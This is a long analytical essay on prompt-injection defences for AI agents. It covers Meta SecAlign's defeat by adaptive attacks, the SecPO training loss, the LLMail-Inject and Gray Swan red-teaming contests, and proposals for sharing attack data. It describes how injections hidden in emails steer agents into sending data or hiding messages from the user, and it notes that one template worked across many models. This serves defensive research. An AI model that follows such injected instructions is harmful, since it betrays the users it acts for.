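On 28 October 2025 Chen and colleagues updated their published code to add adaptive attacks and fix several bugs that had produced wrong numbers in their evaluation. They didn't say whether the October papers had prompted the change. The new attacks choose fake delimiters that are close to the real ones in the model's internal representation, which requires the model's weights. They are much weaker than the search by Nasr and colleagues. The download page for the 8B model lists an 11.5% success rate for them on SEP. When Chen, Peng and colleagues ran the search on the same model and benchmark, with up to 800 attempts per document, it succeeded 89.1% of the time. That result is public, but a developer who reads only the download page will find a low figure for "adaptive" attacks and no mention of the much higher one.

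The latest revision of the paper reports that the earlier method, SecAlign, had badly damaged agents' usefulness. In one test, the user asked an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment. A model trained with injections only at the end of the data had learned to ignore the last instruction, which in this case was the user's own, so it returned a blank reply. Chen and colleagues had hinted at this gap in the original SecAlign paper in 2024, writing that their tests contained one instruction each and that they were unsure how the model would handle several. SecAlign's designers eventually followed this up themselves, though the code was public and anyone could have done so.

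The next repair came in October 2026 with SecPO. Chen, Peng and colleagues identified two causes of the defeat. Meta SecAlign had trained only on weak attacks, and its loss function compared the model with a bad example. In the DPO loss, a frozen copy of the original model reads the same input as the model in training, including the injection. The frozen copy is undefended, so it tends to follow the injection, and the loss discourages the trained model from moving far away from it. SecPO instead gives the frozen copy the clean input *x*_clean, while the model in training still reads the injected input *x*_inj:

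*L* = −log σ( *β* [ log( *π*_θ(*y*_w | *x*_inj) / *π*_ref(*y*_w | *x*_clean) ) − log( *π*_θ(*y*_l | *x*_inj) / *π*_ref(*y*_l | *x*_clean) ) ] ).

As before, *y*_w is the answer to the user, *y*_l is the answer to the attacker, and *β* is 0.1. Suppose the model in training gives these answers log-probabilities of −30 and −80. The frozen copy gives them −60 and −20 when its input includes the injection, and −30 and −120 when it doesn't.

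- With DPO, the difference in brackets is (−30 + 60) − (−80 + 20) = 90. The loss is about 0.0001, so training on this example has practically stopped.
- With SecPO, the difference is (−30 + 30) − (−80 + 120) = −40. The loss is about 4, so training continues to push the attacker's answer down.

In a real training run on the 8B model, DPO lowered the log-probability of the attacker's answer to about −400 and SecPO lowered it to about −700.

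Stronger training attacks cut the search's success rate on the 8B model from 89.1% to 29.2%, and adding the new loss cut it to 12.3%. On AgentDojo, the search succeeded in 78.8% of cases against the Qwen model trained with Meta SecAlign's method and in 8.8% (seven of 80) against the one trained with SecPO. Average scores on six tests of general ability didn't fall. These are the designers' own results, as Meta SecAlign's first figures were. A successful attack on AgentDojo still cost only $34.90 on average.

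This history is good evidence that openness exposes weak defences. Within about three months, outside researchers had shown that Meta SecAlign's low attack success rates did not hold against adaptive attackers, and anyone could read how. It is weaker evidence that openness produced the repair, because Sizhe Chen and David Wagner worked on StruQ, both versions of SecAlign and SecPO, and would have known the recipe anyway. They needed others to supply the attack. The released weights were not essential to defeating Meta SecAlign, since the search only needs a model's replies. Nasr and colleagues used it just as successfully on Google's proprietary detector, Model Armor.

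No known criminal attack has used Meta SecAlign's weights or recipe, so the predicted harm has not shown up in public. But few products appear to rely on the model, so attackers have had little reason to study it. Its record therefore can't show what would happen if a company published the defence that protects millions of users.

The evidence also doesn't show whether closed development would have been slower. Anthropic made Opus 5 far more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 4.8 without publishing how. Chen, Peng and colleagues report that their model is about as secure as GPT-5.5 on AgentDojo, but GPT-5.5 is much larger, and outsiders can't test it without OpenAI's defences. On another benchmark, DTaP, attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time against their model and 20.8% against GPT-5.5, but the two models ran in different agent software.

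A proper comparison would need a company's private records for the same period, showing when staff found each weakness, how long they took to fix it and how many users were exposed in between. Even then, the open and closed histories would not be independent, because some researchers worked on both. Chuan Guo, Milad Nasr and Yuxin Wen, who helped build GPT-Red at OpenAI, had between them earlier published Meta SecAlign and two of the attacks that broke it.

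## How companies and academics work together now

### A paper by three competitors

Researchers at rival companies also work together without changing jobs. The study in which Nasr and colleagues broke twelve published defences has fourteen authors. Nine worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, two at universities (ETH Zürich and Northeastern), two at HackAPrompt, which runs red-teaming contests, and one at a security company.

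The researchers divided the work by type of attack. Milad Nasr of OpenAI built the reinforcement learning attacker and organised the project. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic worked on the gradient attack and Chawin Sitawarin of Google DeepMind on the search attack. Sander Schulhoff and Michael Ilie of HackAPrompt ran the human contest, an idea they had proposed with Florian Tramèr of ETH Zürich. Three people at Google DeepMind had independently thought of something close to Nasr and Carlini's reinforcement learning attack, so the collaboration probably avoided some duplicate work. The paper credits one author at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind with helping the companies cooperate.

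The project had resources that a university would struggle to get. Its reinforcement learning attacker started as a closed model with no safety training, so an outsider without such a model can't repeat the experiment exactly. The search attack is easier to reproduce, and Chen, Peng and colleagues rebuilt it without the original code. Nasr and colleagues published some examples of successful injections, though several are cut short.

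The researchers who attacked twelve defences told every company whose models they used in their contest for human attackers about its purpose and scope. Their ethics statement mentions no warning to the defences' designers and no waiting period before publication. Such steps matter little for an academic prototype that nobody relies on, but more for a product such as Google's Model Armor, though Google DeepMind staff were among the researchers.

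Model Armor was also the only proprietary defence of the twelve. The companies worked together on the attacks, but most of their targets were academic work and open tools. The paper doesn't test the full set of safeguards around ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which their users would most like to know about.

### LLMail-Inject

Microsoft worked with researchers at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and at institutes in Tübingen to run the most open of the large contests. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes how contestants attacked a simulated email assistant much like the one in the inbox example. They succeeded if an email they wrote made the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. On the easier levels, the assistant always read the attacker's email. On the harder ones, the email also had to come up in a search, and on the hardest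 it had to make the assistant send out a profit forecast from another message.

The contest had four levels and two models, Microsoft's Phi-3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Contestants faced each combination with five different protections:

- spotlighting, with random delimiters and datamarking;
- Prompt Shield, Microsoft's own commercial classifier;
- a language model acting as judge;
- TaskTracker, which looks for a change in the model's internal activity after it reads the emails;
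- all of these at once.

Contestants knew how the defences worked, but not the exact delimiters, the system prompt or the name of the email tool. They couldn't see the assistant's replies. After each attempt they learned which steps had succeeded, and failed attempts carried no penalty.

The main phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025. Microsoft then strengthened the defences, blocked close copies of the earlier attacks and held another round in the spring. Altogether 839 people made 461,640 submissions, of which 208,095 were distinct.

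About 29,000 of the distinct submissions made the assistant send the message, but only about 3,000 did so undetected. Text classifiers caught 60–68% of attacks, and the judging model caught 99.4%. Attackers needed five to six times as many attempts against the judging model as against the text classifiers. Attacks succeeded much less often when all the defences were combined. These results are for 2024 models and an attacker who couldn't see the assistant's output, so they probably overstate how well the defences work.

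Abdelnabi and colleagues released the contest software, every submission, and labels showing which defence each one faced and how far it got. A developer can train a detector on the 29,000 attacks that worked on the model and test it on the 3,000 that also evaded detection. Some prize-winning contestants became co-authors of the paper, so they got academic credit as well as money.

Microsoft could publish all this fairly safely because the assistant was simulated and most of the attacks only made it send the word "confirmation". The data could still do harm, though. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks on newer models, the attacks succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-5 Mini and 32% on Meta SecAlign. They also had a language model list the techniques used in successful attacks and write 500 new attacks from that list. Ninety of those worked on GPT-5.4 mini and ten on GPT-5.2.

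Microsoft did not release Prompt Shield or its training data. Outsiders can see which emails got past the classifier, but they can't inspect it to find out why or retrain it to test a fix.

### Gray Swan's contests and their private attacks

Gray Swan, founded by computer scientists from Carnegie Mellon University, runs contests on a larger range of models and publishes much less. Its *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* offered $171,800 in spring 2025. The sponsors were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Experts from UK AISI and its American counterpart served as judges. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the contest, describes submissions going into "open benchmarks", but Abdelnabi and colleagues report that the dataset is not public.

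The contest behind the benchmark in Anthropic's system cards came later that year. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, explain how they built it with the UK institute, its American counterpart CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and several model developers:

1. Gray Swan and its partners wrote 41 scenarios. Each has a harmless user task, a place where an attacker could plausibly put text, and a harmful action. In one, an assistant looks for urgent emails, the injection sits in a marketing email, and the attacker wants the assistant to mark an important deadline notice as read.
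2. A contestant read the conversation so far, wrote an injection and watched how the agent responded. The contestant could revise it as often as they liked. The website hid the models' real names, so people couldn't simply pick the one with the weakest reputation.
3. When the contestant submitted an attack, ordinary code usually checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. In most scenarios a language model also judged whether the agent's reply kept the user in the dark about it.
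4. Gray Swan took up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and scenario. That produced a benchmark of 2,679 attacks.

The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The organisers divided the results like this:

| Who | What they get |
|---|---|
| The public | The test software without the attacks, and 95 attacks that worked on the open-weight model Qwen but on no closed model |
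| Participating developers | All attacks on their own models and on open-weight models |
| UK AISI and CAISI | All the data |
| Other researchers | An evaluation on the full benchmark, if they ask |

The 95 public attacks are about 1% of the successful ones, and they are the weakest. When Dziemian and colleagues tried the benchmark's Qwen attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, none worked. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model, which is a good reason not to publish them. But withholding them means that a student who trains a detector on the public set is using attacks that the best models already resist.

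The rules also keep useful data from developers. The attacks that beat Opus are the ones most likely to work on GPT or Gemini, but only Anthropic and the two government institutes receive them. OpenAI and Google have to wait for somebody to find similar attacks on their own models.

CAISI, the American institute, helped to design the analysis and will use the attack data to improve its own tests, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Universities have a much smaller part. The only one listed among the paper's author affiliations is Carnegie Mellon, where one Gray Swan author has a second post.

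Such a contest also depends on a few very good attackers. Dziemian and colleagues found a template that worked, with hardly any changes, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. All 63 attacks that used it came from one person. If that person had not taken part, several models might have looked safer.

Gray Swan has since repeated the contest regularly with new scenarios, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection AI, lists rounds in every quarter from late 2025 to August 2026. New rounds keep the benchmark up to date, but participating companies receive attacks that they could train their models on before the next test. A better score may then partly reflect training on earlier attacks by Gray Swan's contestants.

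Gray Swan also has customers to keep. Its announcements page, *Latest News*, reports a $40 million investment and lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform. Gray Swan therefore ranks the models of companies that pay it, and it sells a product that blocks prompt injections. This doesn't show that its rankings are wrong, but outsiders can't check them against the attacks, which is a bigger weakness in a commercial benchmark than in an academic one.

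### Tools and code that anyone can use

Companies and universities can often share code more easily than data. Researchers at ETH Zürich, for example, created AgentDojo, which companies now use to test their own defences.

In May 2025, Meta published LlamaFirewall, an open-source toolkit that combines the Prompt Guard classifier with a model that checks an agent's reasoning and a scanner for insecure code. A small developer can install it without paying for a service or sending customers' emails to another company. At least four of LlamaFirewall's developers also worked on the Gray Swan competition paper. Because Prompt Guard is open, several independent groups could measure its errors.

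Google DeepMind's researchers released the code for CaMeL so that others could repeat their experiments. Other groups have since extended the design to several cooperating agents and criticised the way it recovers from errors. A company that wants to use research code in a product still has to maintain the code and connect its own tools to it.

Neither release includes a record of the attacks on Meta's or Google's deployed products, which is what a defender would most like to have from these companies.

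### Bug bounties and private reports

Companies often reward people who privately report software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) explains that companies credit the finder in public notices and may pay for each valid report through a bug bounty programme.

Prompt injection makes it harder to define a valid report. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. A vendor who tries a reported attack once may see it fail and close the case, so a sensible programme would run each attack many times and pay according to how often it works and how much harm it does.

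The largest bounty so far is Indirect Prompt Injection Black, which Gray Swan opened on 20 October 2026. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it offered $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The contest behind the benchmark offered $40,000. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the new contest's targets as production agent harnesses, the software that companies wrap around a model to run its tools. This makes the contest more realistic than earlier ones, although the agents still work in simulated environments so that a successful attack harms nobody.

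Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI companies, sometimes on models without their usual protections. It vets the participants, who sign nondisclosure agreements. These contests can show how much of a product's security comes from the model and how much from the safeguards, but the participants can't share what they learn. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and that the pool of capable and willing people has shrunk. The new website therefore includes beginners' challenges and training certificates.

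A private report only helps if somebody at the company acts on it. Cline left Adnan Khan's report about its bug-sorting agent unanswered for 39 days, until Khan went public. Eight days later, an intruder used the credential that Cline had failed to delete. A small company could avoid both mistakes without any research on prompt injection if it monitored an address for reports and asked the finder to check the fix. One case can't show how long fixes usually take, and companies that respond badly have little reason to publish a timeline.

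### The Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA and other companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026. They want to build open models and tools for defending software and agents, and to use these to find, fix and disclose vulnerabilities. The alliance is now a project of the Linux Foundation, which hosts much of the world's open-source software.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* counted nearly 40 companies at the launch and noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were absent. A week later the alliance had more than 120 members, including Amazon. The longer list of partners that NVIDIA had posted by late October still does not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. It does include the large-model developers Microsoft, Mistral and SpaceXAI, and the research group EleutherAI. It includes no university, although the Open Secure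 AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* invites researchers and governments to take part.

Few of the members' contributions concern prompt injection directly. At the launch they included a system for giving agents verifiable identities, a safe file format for model weights, signed software patches and a tool that searches code for bugs. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*, published in August, lists dozens more but mentions prompt injection in connection with only two, both from NVIDIA. One is Garak, a scanner that tests models for prompt injection, data leaks and jailbreaks before release. The other is a catalogue of "skills", or packages of instructions for agents. NVIDIA scans the skills for injections and signs them so that users can detect later changes.

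Several other tools could limit the damage from an injection without detecting it. NVIDIA's OpenShell restricts what an agent can see and do. Amazon's Cedar is a language for writing rules about who may take which action, and ordinary software enforces those rules. In the inbox example, a Cedar rule could stop the assistant from sending anything in the contracts folder outside the company. Microsoft's RAMPART turns a past incident into a test that runs whenever the software changes, which should catch a fixed flaw if it comes back. Some of these tools, including Garak and Cedar, are older than the alliance, so its main contribution so far may be collecting them in one place.

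NVIDIA has a commercial interest in open models because it sells chips to people who run them and publishes several families of its own. In its launch statement, it urges governments not to impose blanket restrictions on open frontier systems, so the alliance is partly a lobbying effort. Garak and Cedar are still as useful, but the lobbying may help explain why the companies whose best models are closed have stayed away.

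SAFE, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, is the plan that matters most for prompt injection. The Linux Foundation published it for comment on 4 August. Members would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and the exchange would tell the people affected, look for safeguards that keep failing, and publish recommendations. SAFE is still only a proposal, and the companies with the most widely used agents are not among its drafters.

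### Proposals for closer work

Gray Swan could publish its private attacks after a delay. It already reruns old attacks on new models, so it could release each one when it no longer works on any partner's current products. Academics would then have thousands of strong attacks to study instead of 95 weak ones. The obstacle is that released attacks might still work on the older or cheaper models many people use, and no single company can decide that everybody has upgraded. In the original tests, the benchmark's attacks succeeded 53% of the time on Qwen and 51% on one of Amazon's models.

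Developers could also see the attacks that worked on their competitors' models. The British and American institutes have the complete data and could forward any attack that works on several companies' models, without revealing whose model it worked on first. This would take little work. But companies sponsor these contests partly to learn about weaknesses in their own products, and they may not want to pay for improving a rival's. They would also have to trust that nobody will use the attacks in marketing.

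Academic researchers need better access to closed models. A useful programme would keep a fixed version of each model available for about a year, let researchers switch its defences on and off, and let them use the model to help construct attacks. The companies have made similar arrangements for other work. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI already give vetted security professionals versions of their models with fewer restrictions on hacking. But it also shows that outside researchers could use only public models when selected partners were using Anthropic's Mythos Preview to find software flaws.

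The main obstacles to such access are the risk of misuse and the company's control over the results. A model that helps to write injections is useful to criminals, so the company has to vet and monitor its users. A company that chooses its own testers can also exclude its critics, and it can use a nondisclosure agreement to suppress embarrassing findings. As in coordinated disclosure, the contract could give the company a fixed period to respond, after which the researchers may publish their findings even if the company hasn't fixed the problems.

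Shared incident reports would need even less technology. For each case, a company could record what the agent was doing, where the injection came from, which defences it passed and what stopped it. With a few hundred such records, researchers could check whether the attacks in their benchmarks resemble real ones. SAFE could collect the reports, or a government institute could if the large AI companies won't join the alliance. A report can leave out the text of an email and still be useful, so customers' privacy is less of an obstacle than the company's reputation. Reporting a near miss that no customer noticed might lead to questions from regulators, lawyers and the press, which the company can avoid by staying quiet.
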